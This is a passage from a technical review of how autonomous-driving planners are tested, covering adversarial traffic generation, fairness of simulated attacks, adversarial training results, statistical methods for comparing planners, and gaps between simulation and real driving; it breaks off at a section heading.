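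Reinforcement learning produces a driving policy instead of a path. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains such a policy against an existing ego vehicle, to replace the rule-based cars around it. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two possible objectives, one that rewards the adversary for hitting the ego vehicle and another that rewards it for heading to a point where their paths conflict while avoiding other traffic. A trained adversary can respond during the drive, whereas KING's attack is fixed once generated, so a planner may escape it by arriving a moment later.

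Many recent methods generate the adversary's path with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic path in many small steps. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) steers these steps towards a conflict with a planner in nuPlan, while IDM cars make up the rest of the traffic. An attack that would hit a car on its recorded path can miss if a planner is driving and brakes, so *KG-ASG* (2026) runs each attack against the planner and uses the resulting drive to improve the next attempt, for up to five rounds.

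### An adversary for the double merge

In the 2018 double merge, the ego vehicle is in the left lane and one other car is in the right lane, both travelling at 25 m/s. For this example, assume that the other car starts ahead of the ego vehicle with a clear gap of 40 metres between them, and that parked cars block both outer lanes 200 metres from the ego vehicle's start.

The tester first decides which parts of the other car's behaviour can vary. Here, its acceleration is set to −4, −2, 0 or 2 m/s² every 2 seconds for 8 seconds, and it enters the middle lane after 0, 2, 4 or 6 seconds. Its speed must stay between 0 and 30 m/s. The planner fails if the ego vehicle hits a parked car or causes a collision with the other car. Attacks in which the other car hits a parked car or runs into the back of the ego vehicle do not count.

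There are $4^4 = 256$ acceleration sequences and four entry times, which makes 1,024 attacks, few enough for the tester to try them all. The 2018 planner's search is partly random, so it would be sensible to run each attack 30 times, for a total of 30,720 drives.

With a choice every half second, there would be over 4 billion acceleration sequences, so the tester would need a search such as adaptive stress testing. Suppose the search models the likelihood of each acceleration as a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s². Braking at 2 m/s² for two of the original 2-second steps is about six times as likely as braking at 4 m/s² for one step and holding speed for the other. Both sequences slow the car by 8 m/s. If both lead to a crash, the search should return the gentler one.

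Not every crash that the search finds is the planner's fault. A car that travels at speed $v$, reacts after a delay $\rho$ and then brakes at $b$ needs a distance of

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 25 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², this is 12.5 + 39.1, or about 52 metres. An adversary that could stop dead 40 metres ahead would therefore cause a crash whatever the planner did, unless the ego vehicle could swerve. If the other car is still moving, the ego vehicle needs less room.

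Suppose the planner immediately moves into the middle lane and holds 25 m/s. The table compares three permitted attacks with one that breaks the limits. The ego vehicle's delay starts when the other car enters the middle lane. "Gap needed" assumes braking at 8 m/s², and the last column gives the weakest braking that would avoid a collision.

| What the other car does | Speed on entry | Gap on entry | Gap needed | Braking needed |
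|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters after 2 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² | 25 m/s | 40 m | 1 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² for 2 s, enters, keeps braking | 17 m/s | 32 m | 17 m | 5.6 m/s² |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² for 4 s, enters, keeps braking | 9 m/s | 8 m | 41 m | No braking is enough |
| Enters after 2 s and stops dead | 0 | 40 m | 52 m | 11.4 m/s² |

If the planner crashes when the other car has braked for 2 seconds or less, the planner has failed, because the ego vehicle had room to stop. When the other car brakes for 4 seconds first, the ego vehicle hits it before the half-second delay is over.

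Even so, whether that crash was unavoidable depends on the point from which the tester judges the planner. By the time the other car changed lanes, the planner could not avoid it. But that car had been slowing for 4 seconds in a lane with parked cars ahead, so it was likely to move over, and a planner that had eased off when the braking began would have had plenty of room. The tester has to choose the starting point before running the search, or the choice may depend on how well the planner did.

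### Keeping the adversary fair

Early stress tests often found crashes of little use to a developer. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collision in two of the three scenarios they tested. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search mostly produced crashes in which the car had behaved properly, for example when a pedestrian walked into its side. They then counted a crash only if the car had broken rules on safe distances and braking. In most of the crashes found this way, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the drive. The new definition guaranteed some improper behaviour in every crash counted, but it also led the search to more useful cases, such as a car that failed to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor errors.

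Most other methods restrict the adversary's driving. Penalising implausible behaviour can help keep collisions avoidable. When Rempe and colleagues attacked a car that replayed its recorded path, they found an escape from 83.5 per cent of STRIVE's attacks, compared with 73.4 per cent for a version without the learned traffic model. STRIVE's adversaries also accelerated about half as hard. But a path can be reasonable for the other driver and still leave the ego vehicle no way out, as *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) points out.

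Physical limits have the same weakness. They rule out a car that stops instantly, but the attack where the other car brakes for 4 seconds stays within every limit in the example. KING's adversaries follow a model of how cars move and have to stay on the road, yet a rule-based expert driver could not solve about 20 per cent of the scenarios.

The most direct safeguard is to show that the ego vehicle could have escaped. STRIVE runs a second search, which keeps the other cars' paths fixed and looks for a safe path for the ego vehicle. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) tries a fixed list of paths and discards the scene if they all end in a collision. *RiskStage* (2026) also requires the escape to avoid the surrounding traffic and to start no earlier than the attack. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*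 (2026) looks for a path that clears the adversary by 4 metres after a delay of 1 second, and rejects the 15 per cent of attacks for which it finds none.

If one of these searches finds an escape, the simulated crash was avoidable, but an escape may exist even when the search finds none, because the expert may not be good enough or the list of paths may be too short. *SaFeR* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tries to keep the adversary out of situations from which the ego vehicle cannot escape, but it estimates which situations those are from drives with a fixed policy. As *SaFeR* acknowledges, this identifies only some of the situations in which an escape exists, so the method may exclude attacks that are difficult but fair.

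Expecting a planner to find an escape that was identified with hindsight may also be unreasonable. Mei and colleagues define a scenario as solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely. The attack with 4 seconds of braking is solvable by that definition because a policy that happened to slow down at the start would be safe, even though a human driver might have had no reason to slow down.

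In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require the ego vehicle to keep to its original plan until 0.6 seconds after an attack becomes observable. A cut-in becomes observable once the other car has moved more than half a metre sideways and stayed there for 0.4 seconds. The program first designs the attack against the unchanged plan, then keeps the attack fixed while it searches for a response by the ego vehicle. When the program could also move the attacker to meet the ego vehicle's safety requirements, the share of attempts that produced a valid scenario fell from 71 to 1 per cent, because the easiest way to keep the ego vehicle safe was to move the attacker out of the way.

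The program still has access to the attacker's whole path when it plans the response. Zeng and colleagues therefore ran a second check in which the ego vehicle only braked in its lane after the delay. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios and never required braking harder than 2.0 m/s². That is strong evidence that the attacks were fair, but it also means they were mild.

A formula takes less computation than a search but is less reliable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to write crash scenarios, calls a collision avoidable if, at some moment shortly before it, the car had either 5 metres of space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. The stopping distance assumes braking at 6.5 m/s² with no reaction delay, plus a margin of 1.5 metres, which comes to about 50 metres at 25 m/s. Even when there was space to the side, the car may not have been able to reach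 it in time. By this measure, 40 per cent of collisions were avoidable when the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot drove, and 84 per cent when a learned controller drove in the same setup, so the share depends on the planner as well as on the adversary.

### How current planners cope

Zeng and colleagues tested two learned planners on 100 avoidable attacks from each of two collections of driving scenes. They also ran the planners on the same scenes without the attacks. A drive counted as a failure if the planner caused a collision or left the road.

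| Scenes | Planner | Failures without the attack | Failures with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% |

Almost all the additional failures were at-fault collisions with the attacker. The comparison on CommonRoad slightly favours Diffusion Planner, because Zeng and colleagues used its plans as the starting point and dropped scenes where those plans failed.

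In a harder version of the cut-ins, the attacker braked to a standstill after entering the lane, so the ego vehicle had to decelerate at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind it. On 62 nuScenes scenes, Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 9 to 58 per cent and Diffusion Planner's from 2 to 15 per cent. Both planners can evidently crash in situations where timely braking would have prevented the collision.

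A simple planner can be safer under attack than a sophisticated one. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) tested PDM and a simple IDM planner on generated collision scenes. The IDM planner treated the attacker as the car in front and braked early, which kept its collision rate down. PDM, which chooses among several manoeuvres, had greater uncertainty about what the car ahead would do and collided more often.

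### Does training on attacks improve ordinary driving?

Developers can also train a planner on the attacks that make it fail. This training may improve its driving in general or only teach it to resist the same adversary.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, generated new attacks throughout training. For each recorded scene, a motion-prediction network proposed 32 paths for one opponent. CAT compared each path $y$ with the last five drives by the policy in that scene and chose the one with the highest score:

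$$\text{score}(y) = P(y)\sum_{j=1}^{5} P_j\,c_j(y)$$

$P(y)$ is the probability the network assigns to path $y$, and $P_j$ is the probability of drive $j$ under the policy that produced it. $c_j(y)$ is zero if the two paths do not collide. If they do, it is $0.99^k$, where $k$ is the time step of the first collision, so earlier collisions count for more. A path scores well if it is plausible and likely to collide with the car as the current policy drives it. The calculation took about 3 seconds per scene, compared with two and a half minutes for STRIVE, so it was practical to repeat during training.

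On 100 scenes that the policies had not trained on, the results were:

| Training | Crashes, log replay | Route completed, log replay | Crashes, CAT attacks | Route completed, CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks generated in advance | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT attacks, updated during training | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

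The log-replay results are the better evidence about ordinary driving, because nobody designed that traffic to cause a crash. In log replay, training with CAT lowered the crash rate by about a third and hardly changed how much of the route the policy completed. Training against rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but the policy completed about 10 percentage points less of its route, so some of the reduction came from more cautious driving. However, all the scenes were chosen for their complex interactions, and the recorded cars could not react to the policy's driving.

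Hanselmann and colleagues trained a policy further on a mixture of KING attacks and ordinary driving, and its collision rate on new KING attacks fell from 100 to 29 per cent. They also ran a control that most such studies lack, giving the policy the same extra training on ordinary driving alone. This reduced the rate to 57 per cent, presumably because the adversaries follow fixed paths and any change in driving style can make them miss. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore did not come from training on the attacks. But in hand-crafted junction scenarios that KING had not generated, training on the mixture cut the collision rate from 17.5 to 8.1 per cent, while training on ordinary driving alone did not help. This is good evidence that the policy learned more than how to avoid KING's attacks.

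Training on attacks can also make ordinary driving worse. Rempe and colleagues retuned their rule-based planner on a combination of attacks and normal scenes. Its collision rate under attack fell from 68.6 to 51.4 per cent, but its rate in normal scenes rose from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. They then added a second group of settings for dangerous situations and a learned switch between the two groups. This brought the rate in normal scenes back to 4.6 per cent, with a rate of 54.3 per cent under attack.

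Unavoidable attacks are especially unhelpful in training because, if every action ends in a crash, the reward cannot distinguish better actions from worse ones. Mei and colleagues warn that such attacks may also make the policy overcautious. Their method, AlignADV, trains the generator to favour attacks that a rule-based expert can solve, then selects those that suit the policy's current ability. It needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with, and reduced collisions in normal and adversarial traffic.

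Zeng and colleagues examined what the planner learns from the response that accompanies each attack. They trained Diffusion Planner further on several sets of scenes, each mixed with its original data. They then tested it on new attacks from their own generator, attacks from a second generator, and the same scenes without an attack. The last column gives the change in distance travelled, as a share of the human driver's distance, compared with training on the original data alone.

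| Added training scenes | Failures, own attacks | Failures, second generator | Failures, no attack | Change in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 55.3% | 5.4% | – |
| Scenes without attacks | 40.5% | 57.7% | 4.9% | +0.013 |
| Attacks | 34.0% | 53.4% | 3.3% | −0.011 |
| Attacks, with a 1.5 s following gap in the response | 26.7% | 46.5% | 1.8% | −0.037 |

The improvement carried over to the second generator, although both generators used the same original scenes and produced similar kinds of attack. The length of the following gap mattered more than the attacks. A response that kept a 1.5-second gap made the planner considerably safer but slower. On 60 ordinary nuPlan recordings, the planner's failure rate did not change and its progress changed by no more than 0.01. Adversarial training can improve driving beyond the attacks used, but the clearest gains are in situations that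 resemble them.

### Why the share of failed tests is not a crash rate

Testers search for scenarios that are likely to end in a crash, so the planner's failure rate depends heavily on how they search. Flow Planner, unchanged between tests, failed 2 per cent of the original nuScenes scenes, 17 per cent of the standard attacks, 58 per cent of the hardest cut-ins and 46 per cent of the attacks from the second generator. These figures do not measure how often it would crash on the road.

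For example, suppose that in the double merge the planner crashes in 81 of the 1,024 attacks, or 8 per cent, and that the other car doesn't speed up in any of those 81. If the tester then stops the other car from speeding up, only 324 attacks remain. The planner still fails the same 81, but its failure rate rises to 25 per cent.

Calculating a crash rate would require weighting each failure by how often that situation occurs on the road. The likelihood score in adaptive stress testing can provide this weight only if its model of other road users is realistic. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold a steady course on average, wherever the car is, and left a more realistic model to later work.

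A low failure rate does not show that a planner is safe, because the search may have been too weak. Given the same three minutes per route, random search found crashes from 66.7 per cent of KING's starting scenes, while KING found them from 82.5 per cent. A tester who had used only random search would have overestimated the policy's safety. A report on an adversarial test should therefore state the search method, its computing budget and the limits on the adversary.

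An attack designed against one planner may not make another fail. To compare two planners, the tester can therefore run a separate search against each, with the same limits and budget, then try every attack on both.

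## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

If one planner crashes in fewer simulated drives than another, it may be better, or the difference may be due to chance. Chance can enter through the planner's random search, its training, the choice of scenarios and the simulator. Repeating a test averages out only the sources of chance that vary between repeats, so the tester has to decide which sources matter before deciding what to repeat.

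### Where the variation comes from

The 2018 planner's random rollouts can produce different plans from the same position. A planner with a neural network also depends on the training seed, the number that starts the random number generator during training. In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020), the best of five training seeds for a model called CILRS had twice the success rate of the worst. The seed mattered more than random traffic in the simulator. By contrast, three training runs of *CLOVER* (2026) differed by less than 0.1 points on *NAVSIM*, where a trained model gets the same score every time.

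Driving simulators often fail to repeat a run exactly. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant differences between CARLA runs with the same starting conditions. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) tested five combinations of simulator and driving system. Depending on the combination and the safety requirement, between 1 and 74 per cent of tests were "flaky", passing on some runs and failing on others. In one test, the car avoided a bicycle on the first run and hit it on the second.

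Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of Bench2Drive's 220 routes ten times in the CARLA simulator with one driving model (*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*). The number of violations changed between runs on 96 routes, and 46 of those had three or more outcomes. Collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable results. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, although those runs used a different driving model. The CARLA runs nearly always diverged within the first three observations, so the main cause was probably the way the simulator sets up a scene.

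Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) note in *Beyond Infraction Scores* that fixing the random seed does not solve the problem in CARLA. They narrowed the gap between two parked cars in steps and estimated the width at which a driving model attempts to pass in half of its runs. They then resampled the runs at each step to find the uncertainty of that width. The same method would suit the 2018 bottleneck test. A tester could run the planner 30 times at each speed of the oncoming car and estimate the speed at which the planner waits in half of the runs.

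Flaky tests also affect the search for failures. When Amini and colleagues ran each randomly generated test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with one run per test. Two search methods are therefore comparable only if they run each test the same number of times.

A tester can measure how much results vary between repeated runs by running one planner twice on the whole benchmark and counting the scenarios whose result changes. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend a trial with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run.

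### Spread and uncertainty

The quartile bars in the double merge plot by Kurzer and colleagues contain the middle half of the 30 runs at each setting, so they show how much individual runs differ. The uncertainty of the average is smaller, and the usual measure of it is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the runs and $n$ their number. Suppose the average return is 50 and the quartiles are 40 and 60. If the returns roughly follow a normal distribution, $s$ is about 15 and the standard error about 2.7. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true average in 95 per cent of such experiments, is then about 44.5 to 55.5. With 3,000 runs, the quartiles would still be close to 40 and 60, but the interval would shrink to about 49.5 to 50.5.

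Suppose a second planner has an average of 60 and quartiles of 50 and 70. The bars overlap, but with 30 runs each, two equally good planners would differ by this much only about 1 per cent of the time.

Quartiles can also hide crashes. If 24 runs have a return of 50 and six crash with a return of −100, both quartiles are 50 but the average is 20. If the tester repeats the double merge from only one starting position, the interval covers only the randomness of the search in that position, however many runs there are.

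### How many scenarios a test needs

On Bench2Drive's ten-route subset, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues recorded three successes each for UniAD and VAD and two for the constant-speed car. The exact 95 per cent interval for three successes in ten is 7 to 65 per cent. At a true success rate of 7 per cent, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and at 65 per cent, three or fewer would be equally rare. The interval for two successes is 3 to 56 per cent, so ten routes cannot distinguish a 30 per cent success rate from a 20 per cent one. A model would need nine successes to be clearly better than one with three by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

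It is better to calculate the number of scenarios before the test. To distinguish failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each planner needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent scenarios. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equal planners to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For collision rates of 2 and 1 per cent, $n$ is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. The tester would expect about 46 collisions from one planner and 23 from the other.

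| True rates | Scenarios per planner |
|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 290 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

Even the full Bench2Drive is slightly too small to reliably distinguish 30 from 20 per cent this way, and Val14 has only about half the scenarios needed to distinguish 2 from 1 per cent.

Runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, so running 230 scenarios ten times each gives fewer than 2,300 independent results. If each scenario has $m$ runs and the correlation between two runs of the same scenario is $\rho$, the effective number of independent runs is the total divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,300 runs are equivalent to about 420 independent ones.

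Large percentage changes can come from very few events. *MOVER* (2026) added a component to a driving model that learns which regions of the scene to weight most heavily. In an open-loop test, the model had 18 predicted collisions, compared with 29 for a version that weighted all regions equally. That is 38 per cent fewer, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time. Even 14 per cent is too low, because the calculation assumes that the collisions are independent, and several could come from the same scene.

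### Comparing planners on the same scenarios

A test can usually detect smaller differences if both planners drive the same scenarios, since a hard scenario tends to be hard for both. For pass-or-fail results, the evidence of a difference comes from the scenarios that only one planner fails. If the planners are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the one that fails in each of these scenarios.

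Suppose planner A crashes in 20 of 200 scenarios and planner B crashes in 10 of the same 200. If A also crashes in every scenario where B does, their results differ in ten scenarios, and B does better in all ten. If the planners were equally likely to crash, the probability of either one doing better in all ten would be 0.002. If the two never crash in the same scenario, their results differ in 30 scenarios and B does better in 20 of them. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 0.10.

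The totals alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a difference is real. In an example from *CrashDojo* (2026), two ways of testing Diffusion Planner produced contact in 55 and 60 of the same 100 scenes. With those totals, the number of scenes where the results differed could be anything from 5 to 85.

A paired comparison can still be inconclusive. *AETHER* (2026) ran 656 pairs of drives, with log replay in one drive of each pair and reactive traffic in the other. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, an increase of 4 percentage points with a 95 per cent interval from −2 to 10. The data are compatible with no change but also with an increase of 10 points, so they do not show that the traffic model made no difference to at-fault collisions.

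*FAST* (2026) makes that mistake when it treats an interval that includes zero as proof that two policies are statistically equivalent. Under this rule, almost any two planners would count as equivalent if they were tested on very few scenarios. To show equivalence, a tester should first choose the largest difference that would not matter, such as half a percentage point, and then check that the whole interval lies within that margin of zero.

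### Training seeds and repeated runs

Suppose a developer trains $T$ copies of a planner with different seeds and runs each copy $R$ times on the same $S$ scenarios. The variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{TSR}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation between trained copies, $\sigma_S$ between scenarios and $\sigma_R$ between repeats of the same drive. As an invented example, let these be 2, 30 and 15 points, with 220 scenarios. The table shows the standard error of the difference between two such planners. For the paired tests, it assumes that a hard scenario lowers both scores equally, which removes the middle term.

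| Test | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Different scenarios, 3 training seeds, 1 run | 3.4 points |
| Same scenarios, 3 training seeds, 1 run | 1.8 points |
| Same scenarios, 3 training seeds, 10 runs | 1.7 points |
| Same scenarios, 10 training seeds, 1 run | 1.0 point |

When both planners drive the same scenarios, training is the main source of the remaining uncertainty, and running the same three trained copies more times barely reduces it. A search planner without a trained network doesn't have this source of uncertainty, so repeated runs are more useful for it.

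*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained three copies of each model and evaluated every copy nine times. This gives a good estimate of each copy's score, but the 27 results come from only three training runs. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) correctly averages the drives for each seed before calculating the interval across seeds. *MIRA-PRM* (2026) similarly combines the results from a mobile robot's path planner across random seeds within each mission before comparing missions. The 30 searches from one starting position in the double merge should also count as one scenario if the question is how the planner does in general.

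Three training seeds are rarely enough to confirm a small gain. In *MOVER*'s closed-loop test on 220 routes, the new model successfully completed two, one and five more routes than the control on the three seeds. The average gain was 1.21 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.13 to 3.55. A test that counts only which model did better on each seed cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three seeds, and it needs at least six to get below 0.05.

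When runs are not paired, a permutation test measures how often randomly regrouping the results produces a difference at least as large as the one observed. With three runs for each of two methods, there are only 20 possible groupings, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05 (*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, 2026).

### Overlapping scenes and many metrics

Benchmarks often cut several scenes from one recording. These scenes can share a road, weather and even cars, so treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by bootstrapping whole recordings to see how much the result varied. They drew recordings at random, with replacement, and kept all the scenes from each one together. They recalculated the average change in score, repeated the procedure, and took the range that contained the middle 95 per cent of the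 results.

For the smaller ReCogDrive model, resampling individual scenes gave an interval of −0.015 to −0.011 for the change in direction compliance. Resampling recordings gave a wider interval, from −0.021 to −0.008. The decline is still clear, but the first interval greatly overstated the precision of the measurement. Both intervals apply only to the released versions of the model, because neither includes the variation that retraining could cause.

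A tester who checks many metrics is likely to find a difference by chance. With 42 independent metrics and no real differences, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. Holm's correction reduces this risk. The tester sorts the $k$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four metrics give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The first two are below their thresholds of 0.0125 and 0.0167. The third is below 0.05 but above its threshold of 0.025, so it does not count as a finding.

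The correction must include every metric tested, even those left out of the published table, so Zhu and colleagues kept their original set of 42 tests. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) combines the correction with paired tests on the same routes and random seeds.

A small p-value is also a poor measure of the size of a change. NoRD's error in following its own plan changed by only 0.003 metres on average after reinforcement learning, and the interval for that average included zero. The corrected p-value was still below 0.0001 because the test ranked the changes in individual scenes instead of testing their average.

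### What a report should state

A reader can judge a comparison between planners if the report gives:

- the number of scenarios, how the testers chose them, and how many separate recordings they come from
- the number of training seeds, search seeds and repeated runs, and which of these the confidence interval covers
- the number of failures behind each percentage
- the number of scenarios on which only one of the two planners failed
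- the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, calculated beforehand
- every metric tested, and the correction used
- how many results change when the same planner runs twice
- how the testers counted drives that the simulator aborted. With *MOVER*'s first training seed there were two of these, as many as the number of routes by which it beat the control.

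## Checking simulated results against other simulators and the road

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for errors that all the runs share. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, running more drives will not correct the error. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways such differences mislead testers. A simulator that is easier than the road gives false confidence because real failures do not appear in it. A simulator can also give false alarms, so developers look for faults the car does not have.

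### What a planner-only test leaves out

The 2018 evaluation and nuPlan test the planner separately from the rest of the car.

| Gap | What a planner-only simulator does | What it takes to measure the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Supplies positions and speeds directly | Sensor data passed through the full driving system |
| Computing delay | Usually waits for the plan | The car's own software running in real time |
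| Vehicle dynamics | Moves the car by a simple formula | Measurements from the real car |
| Road users | Uses a recording, a rule or a learned policy | Real drivers and pedestrians |
| Rendered images | Uses none | Real and simulated images of the same scene |

A planner-only test cannot reveal perception errors or computing delays. It includes simplified models of vehicle dynamics and other road users, so a tester can vary these to see how sensitive the planner is to them, but the test cannot show which settings are correct. Rendered images become a problem only when a simulator supplies the car's camera input.

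In the 2018 bottleneck test, the simulated planner always received the oncoming car's correct speed, but a perception error could change its decision. At 14 m/s, the oncoming car reaches the parked car in 6.8 seconds, about as long as the ego vehicle needs if it accelerates at once. If the perception module measured 12 m/s, the planner would calculate an arrival time of 7.9 seconds and might go first with an apparent margin of 1.1 seconds, when the real margin was close to zero.

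A tester can find out which gap matters by running the same driving system several times and making more of the set-up real each time. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) did this with a small vehicle carrying a camera and lidar, in four stages: pure software, a real vehicle in a simulated environment, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real driving. If the behaviour changes between two stages, the likely cause is whatever became real. Such comparisons are uncommon. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported more than one kind of measure among sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

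### Running the planner inside the car's software

In *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning*, Yun, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured computing delay inside Autoware, an open-source driving system used on real vehicles. Planning modules in such systems typically have 100 milliseconds to produce each plan. The tested planner turns noise into a path by running a network 11 times. On an ordinary processor, encoding the scene takes 27.5 milliseconds and each network run takes 2.3. The original version encoded the scene again for every run, so a plan would take 11 × (27.5 + 2.3), or about 328 milliseconds. Encoding the scene only once reduced this to 27.5 + 11 × 2.3, or about 53 milliseconds.

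The two versions produce paths that differ by less than 2 millimetres, so a simulator that pauses until the plan is ready would score them almost identically. But a car at 25 m/s travels 8.2 metres in the 328 milliseconds the original version takes to plan, and 1.3 metres in the 53 milliseconds the other version takes. The 328-millisecond figure is a calculation for comparison, since the original version normally runs on a graphics processor.

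Yun and colleagues then drove one simulated route in Tokyo without a collision. The run lasted about a minute, with just over 600 planning cycles at about ten per second. They compared settings of a single planner, so the benchmark cannot yet show whether planners would rank the same in Autoware as in nuPlan.

Tomov and colleagues found a delay problem that was much clearer on the road than in simulation. Before the car can follow a plan, another program has to turn it into a path that the vehicle can physically drive. They tried a fast program, Smoother, and a more thorough one, Lab2Car. In a separate test, Smoother took a median of 14 milliseconds and Lab2Car took 60. With their tree-search planner, the simulated car tapped its brakes about equally often with either program, 0.27 times per run with Smoother and 0.29 with Lab2Car. On the road, the real car tapped its brakes every 1.49 miles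 with Smoother and every 0.60 miles with Lab2Car.

The planner, which ran more often than Lab2Car, may have assumed that the car had already carried out each braking command, and so kept issuing stronger ones. Lab2Car would then have received a sudden command to brake hard when it caught up. Another planner, which starts each plan from the car's measured position, drove more smoothly with Lab2Car. The program that worked best with one planner was therefore unsuitable for another, and even a simulation of the complete driving system barely showed the problem.

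### How well one benchmark predicts another

Comparing a planner's results in two simulators takes far less effort than a road test. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published scores for eight end-to-end planners on NAVSIM, which evaluates a single four-second plan, and Bench2Drive, where the planner drives whole routes in closed loop.

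| Planner | NAVSIM score | Rank | Bench2Drive score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If $d_i$ is the difference between planner $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of planners, then

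$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.90$$

This is a strong correlation, but much of it comes from the three weakest planners, which have the same ranks on both benchmarks. Among the top five, the correlation is only 0.6, and two unrelated rankings of five planners would give a value at least that far from zero about a third of the time. A *NAVSIM* score can therefore help rule out a weak planner, but these data do not show that it is useful for choosing between good ones.

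It is still unclear why SafeDrive fell from third on *NAVSIM* to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the fall to excessive caution, because they say Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. But the version of the score they compare counts slow driving separately, and SafeDrive made more progress on *NAVSIM* than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both overtook it on Bench2Drive.

Progress on *NAVSIM* correlated more strongly with the Bench2Drive score than the collision component did (0.83 against 0.45). All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so the weaker correlation may reflect this narrow range and doesn't mean collisions are less important. In a separate set of seven planners, distance from the human driver's path had no clear relationship with closed-loop scores (−0.36). Cao and colleagues found that scores on the second version of *NAVSIM*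 correlated strongly with closed-loop nuPlan scores.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the published scores may come from slightly different versions of a planner. Both benchmarks are simulations, so their results could agree because they share a mistake.

### Simulators that rebuild recorded scenes

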